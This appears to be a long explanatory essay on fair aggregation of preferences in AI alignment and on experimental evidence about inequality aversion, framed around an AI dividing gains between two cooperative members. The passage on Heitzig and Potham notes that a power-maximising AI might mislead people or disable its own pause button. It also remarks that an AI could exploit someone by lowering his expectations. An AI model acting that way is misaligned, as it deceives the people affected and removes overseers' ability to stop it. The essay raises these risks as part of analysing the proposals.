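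A model trained on people's preferences can favor a small majority every time. In an example from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), slightly more than half the people prefer one answer and the rest prefer another. Without some restraint on training, the model always gives the majority's answer. Kim and colleagues propose making the chance of each answer reflect how many people rank it first. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also reports, from a controlled test, that averaging preferences serves minority groups worse.

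### When training breaks unanimity

The Borda count never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers, but real reward models can. They calculate scores from features of the answers, so they can't improve one answer's score without altering others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model fitted in the usual way can score an answer above one that everyone prefers.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens with an example of one judge and three answers. One answer differs greatly from the other two on feature A. The other two are nearly identical, and the judge prefers the one that is slightly better on feature B, although it is slightly worse on feature A. If the total weight the model can give its features is limited, it fits the data best by putting almost all the weight on A, which separates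 the very different answer from the others but ranks the close pair in the wrong order. With several judges, their disagreements can have the same effect as the limit.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem can still occur with more flexible models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They restored unanimity for simple models, but only under idealised conditions in which the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are all the same size. This suggests developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully.

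In these constructed examples, the answers in the wrong order are almost the same, so a single mistake may do people little harm. But Halpern and colleagues note that strong training on the scores can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in what the model does. This kind of error is also hard to justify as fair, since it makes everyone worse off.

### Building a fairer rule into training

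Some researchers estimate the preferences of different groups separately and then combine them by an explicit rule. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes how Zhong and colleagues trained a single policy to maximise the sum, the Nash product or the position of the worst-off party. Others focus on the group that the model fits worst. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that one such method, which reduces the largest error for any group, doesn't help a group with a smaller error, even if the model could serve that group much better.

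Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe how an AI's designers can maximise total welfare while requiring that nobody falls below a chosen level. They summarise a model by its "impact", a list of numbers that captures how its choices affect people once it is in use. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, their welfare is also a weighted sum of the numbers in that list, so the designers can impose this minimum.

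In the cooperative, a floor of 5.5 units would leave Z as the best option. Raising it to 6 would rule out Z and make X the best, and raising it to 6.5 would leave only Y. The highest floor that everyone can reach gives the same result as maximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that setting a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. To choose X by a weighted sum, the AI would have to count each of Bob's units between four and five times as much as each of Alice's.

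A test of the method used the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Maximising total welfare and ordinary pooled training both left some people worse off than if the AI had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and accommodating a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction. The test reduced people's preferences to weights on 15 features, so the floors' guarantee doesn't cover anything people care about that those features miss.

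A more radical proposal is for AI to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, without relying on their preferences at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025) make this proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, arguing that people's preferences change and are hard to infer. In the simplest case, someone who can choose between k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so having two options gives a person 1 bit and having no choice gives them none.

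To combine people's power at a given moment, the AI adds up 1/k for everyone, where k is the number of options a person has, and tries to make the total small. Suppose Bob and Alice have two options each, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI took away one of Bob's options, his part alone would be 1, so the total would be more than 1 even if Alice gained a million options. Under this rule, reducing one person from two options to one is always worse than leaving things as they are if the only benefit is more options for one other person who already has at least two.

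It is much less strict about gaps between people who have plenty of options. If the figures for X, Y and Z counted effective options, the totals would be about 0.267, 0.287 and 0.265, so the AI would narrowly choose Z. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI dividing a fixed amount of resources to prefer equal shares unless power rises much faster than resources. Bob's actual envy would have no special influence, because the AI doesn't try to find out what he wants.

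But the same aim could lead an AI to mislead people about one another if that made them more powerful overall, or to disable its own pause button if it thought it was very helpful. Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small simulated world, where the AI learned to fetch a key and open a door for a person without knowing where the person wanted to go. The simulation had only one person, so it did not test how the AI would divide power.

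### Which compromise do people prefer?

Earlier experiments mostly compared the sum with maximin, and Moore and colleagues cite two in which people favoured the sum. Their own study compared the sum with the Nash product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or lengthened people's lives.

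In one scenario, one proposal would save one group $1 a visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher Nash product (132,651 against 10,201). Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts of areas, volumes or both. Each condition had 102 participants.

When the rules disagreed, people chose the option with the highest Nash product 54% to 76% of the time, depending on the charts, and the option with the highest sum 11% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would have given 33% for each. The Nash product also predicted their choices better than maximin. It predicted them better than a sum with a penalty for inequality in every version where those two rules disagreed.

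The lowest figure for the Nash product, 54%, came from people who saw no charts. They also chose the expected option only 42% of the time when the sum and the product agreed, so many of them may have struggled with the numbers. The charts helped, and people favoured the Nash product even with the area chart, which made the sum easier to see.

The experiment supports X over Z more clearly than it supports the Nash product in general. In the main scenarios, each group could gain only 1, 51 or 101, so maximising the sum often meant leaving one group with almost nothing. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to spread the benefits. Participants were also judging other people's gains, so they had no reason to feel envy or to give up anything themselves.

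The choice of rule often makes no difference. When Moore and colleagues drew gains at random from 1 to 101, the sum and the Nash product gave different results in about 17% of scenarios. When they applied both rules to existing datasets, the results differed in 15% of cases in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, but in less than 1% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save.

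Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models of the time. GPT-4 favoured the Nash product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where both rules favoured the same option, it chose that option more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the Nash product. It did better when the gains were drawn at random. Claude 3 behaved similarly, while smaller models were closer to guessing. Those models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would choose.

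A more recent experiment tested whether a model would find gains for everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One proposed a plan for a vote, and any of the three could block it. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, but only 6 of 60 games ended in agreement on one of them. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31, about as many as picking plans at random would have produced.

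## How often people turn down unequal gains

Bob turns the plan down if his α, the weight he puts on being behind, is above 0.25. Dictator games, in which one person chooses between outcomes and the other can do nothing in return, are the most useful experiments for finding out how common that is. In the better-known ultimatum game, people can reject a stingy offer, so a refusal may be a way of punishing the person who made it rather than a reaction to the gap.

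### Choices that waste money

In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) designed choices in which reducing inequality usually meant wasting money. Fifty-eight students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley each made 50 decisions about how many tokens to keep and how many to pass to an anonymous participant. Three tokens were worth a dollar. Only one randomly chosen decision per person was paid out, and people earned about $32 on average.

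On a graph, the available choices looked like two steps of a staircase. Suppose Bob can have up to 60 tokens if Alice gets no more than 40, or up to 30 if she gets no more than 90. The corners of the steps, where Bob gets 60 and Alice 40 or Bob gets 30 and Alice 90, waste no tokens. The best equal split is 40 each, which gives Bob 20 fewer tokens than the first corner without giving Alice any more. Bob can also take 60 and give Alice only 10, which leaves her with 30 fewer tokens than the first corner and gains him nothing.

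Fisman and colleagues left out five people who often picked points at which both the chooser and the other person could have had more, leaving 2,636 decisions by 53 people. In 71% of these, the chooser took a corner, almost always the one that was better for themselves. In the other 29%, the chooser gave up tokens without benefiting the other person (213 decisions), lowered the other person's payoff without gaining anything (513), or did both (36).

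In all 213 decisions that cost only the chooser, the chooser was ahead and gave up money to reduce inequality. Fehr and Schmidt had ruled this out, but ten of the 53 people did it at least some of the time. If Alice is like those ten, she might prefer 9 units to 10 even if nobody else gets the tenth.

By contrast, 424 of the 513 decisions that cost only the other person increased inequality, including 215 that left the other person with nothing. The results for individuals suggest that spite was not widespread, and much of the harm may have come from indifference. Only three people consistently left the other person with nothing, and at 50 decisions each, they could account for up to 150 of the 215. Another seven took as much as they could for themselves and left varying amounts to the other person, with no sign that they were trying to get further ahead. The pointer started each round at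 zero for both people, so someone who didn't care about the other person had little reason to move it far in the other person's favor.

The largest group, 26 people, took the most they could for themselves and then gave the other person as much as possible. Fisman and colleagues call such preferences lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Someone with these preferences would accept the plan however far ahead it put Alice. Fifteen of the 26 faced at least one choice in which they would end up behind and could have reduced the other person's payoff to their own level at no cost to themselves, but none of them did.

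But people rarely faced such a choice, and 11 of the 26 never did in 50 rounds. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about how Alice would behave than about how Bob would.

### Equal payoffs against a larger total

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put people in Bob's position. They ran 29 short games with 467 participants, who earned an average of about $9 in Barcelona and $16 in Berkeley. In seven of the games, one person chose between two ways of paying themselves and one other person. The table gives the chooser's payoff first, with the Barcelona amounts converted from pesetas.

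| Option A (chooser, other) | Option B (chooser, other) | Choosers | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, $4 | $4, $7.50 | 26 | 69% |
| $4, $4 | $3.75, $7.50 | 32 | 50% |
| $2.80, $2.80 | $2.63, $5.25 (Barcelona) | 48 | 48% |
| $0, $0 | $2, $8 | 36 | 100% |
| $7, $2 | $6, $6 | 22 | 73% |
| $4.20, $2.10 | $3.50, $4.90 (Barcelona) | 36 | 33% |
| $8, $0 | $4, $4 | 32 | 22% |

The choice between nothing and an unequal gain is the closest to Bob's. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, someone who gets $2 while another person gets $8 has a score of 2 − 6α, so they should prefer that both get nothing if α is above one third. All 36 people took the money. Fehr and Schmidt gave 70% of people an α of 0.5 or more to fit earlier bargaining experiments, which implies that about 25 of the 36 should have refused.

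The chooser in the first game got $4 either way, so refusing cost them nothing. Anyone with a positive α should have kept the other person at $4, but only 31% did. Some of that 31% may have wanted to be ahead of the other person whenever possible, rather than equal. Charness and Rabin found no higher rate of levelling down in any of their other games.

About half the choosers went further and gave up some of their own money to put someone else ahead. In Berkeley, it cost them 25 cents to give the other person another $3.50. People were still more willing to help when they didn't end up behind. In two of the games, choosers could give up 100 units of laboratory money to give the other person 400. When this made the payoffs equal, 73% did it, but only 33% did when it put the other person ahead.

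Charness and Rabin concluded that people care about the total and about whoever has least, more than about gaps. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of the field, write the model as a formula that can be put like this:

U = (1 − λ)·own payoff + λ·[δ·lowest payoff + (1 − δ)·total payoff]

λ is how much a person cares about the group, and δ is how much of that concern goes to the worst-off member. Both range from 0 to 1. The plan raises Bob's own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total, so he accepts it whatever his λ and δ are. Giving up 25 cents so that someone else gains $3.50 lowers both the chooser's payoff and the lowest payoff by 25 cents but raises the total by $3.25. If δ is zero, the chooser makes this trade when λ is above about 0.07.

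This model, concern for the total and the worst off, was consistent with 97% of the choices in the seven games, compared with 75% for dislike of gaps. The comparison favours it, though, because a model that allows either option in a game can't be wrong about that game. It ruled out an option in only two games, the first and fourth in the table, where it predicted 54 of 62 choices correctly. Dislike of gaps ruled out an option in the first three games and predicted 49 of 106 choices correctly. That is a poor result for a theory built to explain such choices, but it comes from a few games in which the chooser would end up behind.

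Fehr and Charness point out that someone who cared only about their own money could also let the other person have $7.50 when it costs nothing. The people who paid 25 cents are better evidence of concern for the total. Another objection is that economics students, who made up much of the Barcelona group, may care less about equality. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt found in 2006 that people outside economics put substantially more weight on it. However, the Berkeley group came from a wider range of subjects and made almost the same choices in the game that both groups played. The fact that nearly all of them were students matters more than what they studied.

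Charness and Rabin also had people divide money between two others, which is closer to the AI's position. In Barcelona, the choosers didn't know what they themselves would be paid, so they couldn't easily compare themselves with anyone. Of 24 people, 54% preferred giving the others 750 and 375 pesetas to giving them 400 each. But when the alternative was 1,200 for one and nothing for the other, 82% of 22 people chose 400 each. Many people were willing to take a little from one person to give another much more, but few would leave someone with nothing. In neither game did the unequal option pay both people more than the equal one.

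### What an average α says about Bob

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The weighted average for α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.302 and 0.642. For β it was 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. With these averages, Bob refuses the plan, although the sum of his and Alice's scores favours it.

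Whether Bob refuses depends heavily on which estimates we use. Fehr and Charness cite a later version of the meta-analysis, with 297 estimates from 41 articles, which raises the average α to 0.533. But many of the estimates come from games in which people respond to each other's moves, so a high α may partly reflect a wish to punish. The table shows the results of applying several of the published figures to the plan.

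| Estimates used | α | Bob's score for the plan | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, 2022 version | 0.467 | 4.13 | Refuse |
| All studies, later version | 0.533 | 3.87 | Refuse |
| All studies, corrected for selective reporting, 2022 version | 0.340 | 4.64 | Refuse |
| Individual choices only, 2022 version | 0.239 | 5.04 | Accept |
| Dictator games only, later version | 0.266 | 4.94 | Refuse |
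| Median of all estimates, unweighted, 2022 version | 0.12 | 5.52 | Accept |

In the experiments that best isolate Bob's dislike of the gap, the average α is 0.239, almost exactly at his threshold of 0.25. The standard error is 0.084, so the true average could easily be on either side of the threshold. Nunnari and Pozzi also found that 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative. A negative α means people are pleased when someone who is already ahead gains more.

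Even with a precise average α, we would not know how many people refuse. Suppose nine people in ten have an α of 0 and the tenth has an α of 4.67. The average is 0.467, but only one person in ten would turn the plan down. If everyone had an α of 0.467, they all would. Fehr and Schmidt chose a similarly lopsided distribution, in which the 10% of people with an α of 4 account for almost half of the average of 0.85.

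An average can also hide people who object. In one study from the meta-analysis, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found three groups, with α at −0.159 for 40.5% of people, −0.065 for 47.4% and 0.437 for the remaining 12.1%. The average is −0.042, and someone with that α would welcome Alice's gain. But someone in the smallest group would score the plan at about 4.25 and refuse it.

The average is more useful to an AI that adds up everyone's scores. Because the Fehr-Schmidt function is linear, the total loss from being behind depends only on the average α of the people who are behind. For a plan that needs each member's consent, the AI would have to know which people are above the threshold.

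### Half the Swiss and almost no students

To find out how people differ, researchers offer each person many choices at different prices. In the Equality Equivalence Test, developed by the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer, people choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one that puts them either ahead or behind. Their choices show whether they would pay to raise or lower the other person's payoff when they are ahead and when they are behind. Altruistic people pay to raise it in both cases, while envious or spiteful people pay to lower it in both. Inequality-averse people pay to raise it when they are ahead and to lower it when they are behind. Selfish people won't pay to do either.

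Fehr and Charness compare this test's results in student samples and broader population samples. In the student samples, 29% to 58% of people were selfish and 7% to 12% were inequality averse. In the broader samples, only 5% to 20% were selfish and 23% to 68% were inequality averse. Envious people made up 2% to 10% of the student samples and 8% to 14% of the broader ones. The published version of the review (Fehr and Charness, 2025) concludes that purely self-interested people are a minority.

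Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, compared 815 people chosen to represent the Swiss population with 65 students in Zurich. Each person made 12 decisions about dividing money with an anonymous participant, one of which was actually paid out. People could give up money to increase the other person's payoff in some decisions and to reduce it in others. Each decision had seven options, including one that made the payoffs equal.

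Epper and colleagues used an algorithm that groups people who make similar choices, without specifying the groups in advance. It found three main groups in the Swiss population:

- 50.8% mostly equalised payoffs, even when that meant paying to reduce the other person's.
- 34.4% paid to help people who had less but did not pay to hurt people who had more.
- 14.8% mostly took as much as they could for themselves.

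About 55% of the students were selfish and 41% were altruistic, with no inequality-averse group. If students had the same preferences as everyone else, Epper and colleagues would have expected at least 20 to 30 of them to choose equality most often in both kinds of decision, but they found only one who did.

This makes it risky to generalise from the Berkeley and Barcelona experiments. A student in Bob's place might well accept the plan, while many members of a mixed-age cooperative might not. Half the Swiss wouldn't necessarily refuse it, though, because the groups reflect choices at several prices, and someone who pays a little to close a large gap might not give up a fifth of their pay.

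Age accounted for much of the difference. Among the Swiss, α was about 0.75 higher for a person 50 years older, other things equal. A university degree was associated with an α 0.45 lower than compulsory schooling alone, and men's α was 0.59 lower than women's. Income made no clear difference. Among people who didn't state their income, the predicted α is about 0.11 for a 25-year-old man with a degree, who would accept the plan, and about 1.83 for a 70-year-old woman with only compulsory schooling, who would refuse it.

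An AI shouldn't guess an individual's preferences from these characteristics. Together they explained only about 12% of the variation in α, so many people differ greatly from the prediction. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether people become more averse to inequality as they age or whether older generations always were.

Nunnari and Pozzi found no significant difference between students and other people. Their evidence on this point is limited, though, because most of the studies used college students and only four had representative samples. They also grouped those four with studies that used unrepresentative samples of adults. Epper and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving both groups the same choices, but they had only 65 students, all from two universities in the same city, and tested them more than a year after the general population.

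### Children who refuse sweets

Research on children suggests that people begin to mind being behind in childhood. For *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept an allocation of treats or reject it, in which case neither child got anything.

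When the deciding child was offered one treat and the other child four, both gained if the decider accepted. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a child should refuse if α is above one third, the same threshold as for the Berkeley students who chose between nothing and a split of $2 and $8. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected such offers more often than equal ones. Although not every child refused, these results differ sharply from those for the students, all 36 of whom took the money. However, the children sat face to face, while the students decided anonymously. Bob's position is more like the children's because he knows Alice.

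Blake and colleagues also offered some children four treats when the other child would get one. Only in Canada, Uganda and the United States did children come to reject this more often than an equal split, and they did so at a later age than they came to reject getting less. Aversion to getting less than others therefore seems more widespread than aversion to getting more, at least among children. In the meta-analysis, the average α (aversion to getting less) is also higher than the average β (aversion to getting more), but the difference is not statistically significant. In the individual choices, the order is reversed.

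### From a few dollars to lasting gains

Most of these choices involved a few dollars. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, people would make the same choices with larger amounts, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 also multiplies every score by 1,000. Real people may not. Someone who would give up $2 to stop a stranger getting $8 might hesitate to give up $2,000 to stop a stranger getting $8,000.

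Fehr and Charness report that many forms of concern for others' payoffs also appear when as much as $10,000 is at stake. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as a product of small sums. But the finding covers sharing, cooperation and punishment together, so we can't infer from it how many people would give up $10,000 to keep someone else from getting more.

The gains from an AI might also last for years. In the experiments, the gap between two strangers has little effect on their lives after they go home. If Alice earns more than Bob every week, she can keep outbidding him for housing, and he is reminded of the difference whenever they meet. He might therefore object more strongly than people in the experiments do. But he would also have a stronger reason to accept, because turning down the plan would cost him extra pay every week rather than a single payment.

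It is also hard to tell whether the gap that matters is in payoffs or in overall wealth. Participants usually knew what the other person would get from the experiment, but not whether that person was rich or poor. Someone who equalises payoffs in the laboratory may be following a rule about how to share a windfall between strangers. Bob might insist on equal shares with an anonymous partner, but be glad for Alice to get more if he knew she had large debts.

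An AI might try to avoid these problems by describing the plan to Bob and asking whether he would accept it. Charness and Rabin also asked students in Barcelona what they would do in imaginary games. Some of the answers suggested a stronger dislike of gaps than people showed when choosing with real money. If Bob is like those students, he may tell the AI he would refuse the plan, then accept it when the raise is really offered.

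## Whether people object to being behind or to being treated unfairly

Bob may turn down the plan because he minds being behind Alice, or because he thinks she or the AI has treated him unfairly. The difference matters because an AI can often answer a complaint of unfairness without giving up the gains. It could toss a coin for the larger share, or show Bob that Alice did more of the work. If he only minds being behind, neither would help, and the AI would have to narrow the gap or accept that he will object.

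### What a refusal can mean

Werner Güth and colleagues published the first experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982. In the game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with a second person, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, neither gets anything. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders rarely accept offers well below 20% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, which responders almost always accept.

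Suppose Alice proposes to keep $8 out of $10 and Bob refuses his $2. He may envy her $8. He may want to punish her for a greedy offer, without minding the gap itself. Or he may believe that people should share a windfall equally, in which case he might also refuse $8 if that left her with $2. These motives can't be separated using the Fehr-Schmidt function. This is partly why Charness and Rabin used simpler games, in which people became more willing to reduce someone's payoff after that person had acted selfishly.

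How people get their roles also affects what they consider fair. When participants bid for their roles in an auction, the proposer's role cost about twice as much as the responder's. Güth and Kocher report that proposers then typically offered about a third of the money, and hardly anyone split it equally. Equal splits may be common in the ordinary game because neither person has done anything to earn the money.

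People also refuse less often when refusing wouldn't prevent the inequality. Fehr and Charness describe a version with several competing responders, in which the proposer can still make a deal if one of them refuses. Responders accept much smaller offers in this version. An AI could use this by letting each member opt out separately. If Bob opted out, Alice would still get her 10 units and he would stay at 5. His Fehr-Schmidt score would be 5 − 5α, against 6 − 4α if he joined, so he would join however large his α was, though he might still resent the gap.

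### Offers that nobody chose

Researchers separate a dislike of the gap from a wish to punish by keeping the offer the same and changing how it came about. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied what else the proposer could have offered. Fehr and Charness report that 44% of responders refused 2 out of 10 when the proposer could have offered 5, but only 18% refused when the proposer had no alternative. The Fehr-Schmidt function can't explain the difference, because it gives the responder the same score in both cases.

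Another method is to let chance make the offer. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept smaller offers from a random device than from a person who stands to gain. Theo Offerman later let people pay one unit to raise or lower another person's payoff by four. Fehr and Charness report that 83% retaliated when the other person deliberately hurt them, but only 17% did when chance caused the same harm. Those figures come from very small groups.

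The largest of these experiments, reported in Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest's *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations* (2007), used a representative sample of Dutch adults. In it, 324 responders considered offers from another person, and 255 considered offers that a computer had drawn at random. In both cases, another participant would get the rest of the €10. Each responder decided in advance which of eight possible offers to accept. The table leaves out the €0 offer because responders lose no money by refusing it.

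| Responder's share of €10 | Refused when a person chose | Refused when a computer drew it |
|---|---|---|
| €1.50 | 85% | 68% |
| €3 | 68% | 51% |
| €4.50 | 7% | 9% |
| €5.50 | 8% | 6% |
| €7 | 32% | 27% |
| €8.50 | 42% | 40% |
| €10 | 45% | 43% |

Half the responders gave up €3 to stop a stranger from getting €7, although the stranger had done nothing to cause the offer. Bellemare and colleagues estimated an average α of 1.89 when intentions played no role, and found that low offers from a person added about 0.38. Both figures are rough, and the first is much higher than most other estimates, but someone with an α anywhere near 1.89 would reject Bob's plan even if a computer had picked it at random. Intentions mattered relatively more to young, highly educated people, which may be one reason laboratory experiments, which mostly use students, tend to find larger effects.

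Envy can't explain the refusals in the last three rows, where the responder would have been ahead. Many of the people who refused probably thought equal shares were right. Others may have been too proud to take a stranger's money, or suspicious of such a generous offer. Bellemare and colleagues suggest both as reasons why older people refused high offers from a person.

Expectations also mattered, since people who thought low offers were unlikely refused them more often. Bellemare and colleagues predicted from their model that if people expected proposers to be stingy, they would accept low offers from a person even more often than they accepted them from the computer. An AI might therefore reduce Bob's objection by telling him early on that the gains will be unequal. But it would be exploiting him if it lowered his expectations to get him to settle for less.

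### Can moral principles explain refusals?

Someone might refuse a low offer on principle, without minding being behind. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, tested this idea in a model where people partly judge an action by what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A parameter κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight a person gives to that question, and 1 − κ is the weight on the money they actually get. In a simple version of the model, a responder refuses an offer of y out of a total of w if:

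(1 − κ)·y < α·(w − 2y)

This applies to people who would offer others at least the minimum they would accept themselves. Suppose w is $10 and α is 0.5. Bob refuses anything below $2.50 when κ is 0. When κ is 0.4, he refuses anything below about $3.13, because he gives less weight to his own money and the same weight to the gap. But if α is 0, he accepts every positive offer, however moral he is.

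Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite drives refusals and that morality only amplifies it. But by spite they mean aversion to being behind, and their model leaves out any wish to return unkindness. If Bob refuses in order to punish Alice's greed, the model can explain his choice only as aversion to being behind (a positive α). The result therefore doesn't rule out punishment as the real motive.

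Applying the model to 96 people from an earlier experiment also revealed two types who would refuse very low offers. One type, 29% of the sample, would give away nearly 40% of a sum they could keep. The other, 38% of the sample, would give away nothing. So an AI shouldn't assume that someone who refuses a low offer is ungenerous. The model predicts refusals far less well than it sorts people into types. It implies an average minimum acceptable offer of about 3% of the total, compared with 33% in another experiment.

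### Merit and luck

If people object to unfairness, they should mind a gap less when the person ahead has earned it. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Bertil Tungodden and colleagues tested this with about 65,800 people in 60 countries, in a study that Fehr and Charness describe. Each participant was a spectator who could redistribute money between two workers, one with $6 and the other with nothing. The worker with $6 had either won a lottery or performed better. The decision didn't affect the spectators' own pay, so envy of the workers is unlikely to have influenced them.

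The researchers measured inequality on a scale from 0, when both workers got the same, to 100, when one got everything. On average, spectators left 26 points more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck. The difference was 50 to 60 points in countries such as Canada and Portugal, but close to zero in India and China, where most spectators accepted inequality from either source.

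In a third version, luck decided who got the $6, and giving the poorer worker $1 cost the richer worker $2. Spectators left only 5 points more inequality than when redistribution was free. In most countries, the source of the inequality mattered more to spectators than the total. Many would presumably care how Alice came to get 10 units, even if they had no stake in the plan.

In most countries, 20% to 30% of spectators wanted equal shares regardless of merit. Fehr and Charness also report an experiment in which 60% of inequality-averse people and 70% of altruistic people gave more to a better performer, while the rest always divided the money equally. If the same proportions hold for the Swiss sample in *The Missing Type*, where about half the people were inequality averse and a third were altruistic, about 30% of the Swiss would insist on equal shares even when one person had done better.

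To allow for merit, Fehr and Charness suggest a version of the Fehr-Schmidt function in which people compare what they get with what they consider their fair share, instead of with what others get. If y is Bob's share and f is the share he considers fair:

U = y − α·max(f − y, 0) − β·max(y − f, 0)

The plan creates 16 units. If Bob thinks he should get half, his score is 6 − 2α. He now has 5 units, which he considers fair, so he prefers the present only if α is above 0.5. If he thinks Alice's extra work entitles her to 10 units, he considers the remaining 6 his fair share and accepts the plan whatever his α is. On this account, a good reason for the gap can change his mind without making the gap smaller.

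But people can accept a gap for bad reasons. Fehr and Charness cite several studies in which most people judged workers by their performance even when they knew some had worked under worse conditions. Suppose the AI gives Alice better tools than Bob and then shows him how much more she produces. He may accept her larger share as earned, although the AI's choice created the difference.

### Unequal pay at work

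Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani tested a similar idea among Indian factory workers in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018). For a month, workers on some small teams all received the same daily wage, while workers on others were paid according to their productivity at the start. Among workers who earned the same amount, having unequally paid teammates reduced output by 0.24 standard deviations and attendance by 12% on average. Workers on unequally paid teams also cooperated less well, even when they could have gained by cooperating.

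When workers could clearly see that their better-paid teammates produced more, unequal pay had no detectable effect on output, attendance or cooperation. The rule for setting pay was the same in every unequal team, so the workers' reactions depended on whether they could see a reason for the inequality. An AI that divides gains by contribution might therefore prevent much of the resentment by making each member's contribution visible. This wouldn't help if the gap had nothing to do with contribution, as when a medical treatment works for only one person.

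*Inequality at Work* (2012), by David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez, studied how people react when they learn about a pay gap without being given a reason for it. The researchers told randomly chosen employees of the University of California about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for similar jobs in their department became less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those who earned more were no more satisfied than before. Rank mattered more than the size of the salary difference, which fits a dislike of being behind. But employees who discover that they rank low among people with similar jobs may also suspect unfair treatment, and the experiment couldn't separate that suspicion from a dislike of being behind.

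People can also feel badly treated when no colleague is ahead of them, if their employer pays them less than it led them to expect. In a German experiment that Fehr and Charness describe, a job announcement gave an expected wage of €15 an hour. People who received €10 produced 21% less than those who received €15, while a surprise raise to €20 had almost no effect.

### Do people mind inequality at all?

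The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017) that no evidence shows people mind economic inequality itself. They think people object to unfairness, which often accompanies inequality. When researchers asked Americans to describe an ideal distribution of wealth, the average answer gave the richest fifth about three times as much as the poorest fifth. In another study, children had to divide five erasers between two boys who had cleaned their room. Many threw the fifth eraser away to avoid favouring one boy, but if one had worked harder, they were happy to give it to him.

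The Dutch experiment is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this view. The computer was as likely to favour one person as the other, and nobody had behaved badly, yet half the responders gave up €3 to prevent a gap. Starmans and colleagues could reply that a lottery is a fair way to assign a single eraser but not €10, which two people can easily share. Neither person had earned more, so any unequal split might seem unfair. That is plausible, but it makes an unearned gap unfair by definition. Their view would then differ from inequality aversion only when someone has a special claim to a larger share. Even in those cases, some people choose equal shares when one person has performed better, which is a problem for their view.

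We also can't infer much about Bob from the evidence about ideal societies. Someone can think doctors should earn more than cleaners and still be upset when a colleague overtakes them.

### When an AI makes the division

There is little direct evidence on how people react when an AI gives them less than someone else. Experiments with random devices are an imperfect guide because an AI chooses between plans. Bob can ask why it didn't pick a more equal one, just as responders could ask why the proposer hadn't offered 5. Even if he doesn't think the AI is greedy, he may suspect whoever wrote its instructions, especially if that was Alice. The results from Falk and colleagues suggest that if no better plan for Bob existed, the AI should show him that. This may help less in some cultures, since Fehr and Charness report that people in many non-Western societies give intentions less weight when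 they judge harmful acts.

The closest evidence comes from software that divides goods. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which people considered a platform's division fairer when they could change it, but not when the procedure and outcome were explained to them. The finding about explanations seems to conflict with the Indian experiment, but seeing a teammate produce more is different from reading how an algorithm works. Other studies the paper cites found that people didn't consider complex procedures fairer than simple ones such as taking turns to pick.

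The AI could give Bob some control without letting him block the gains. It could offer several plans that leave both members better off and let them choose, or let them trade tasks and rewards afterwards. If the only available plan gives Bob 6 and Alice 10, however, there may be nothing for him to change.

### How much each motive explains

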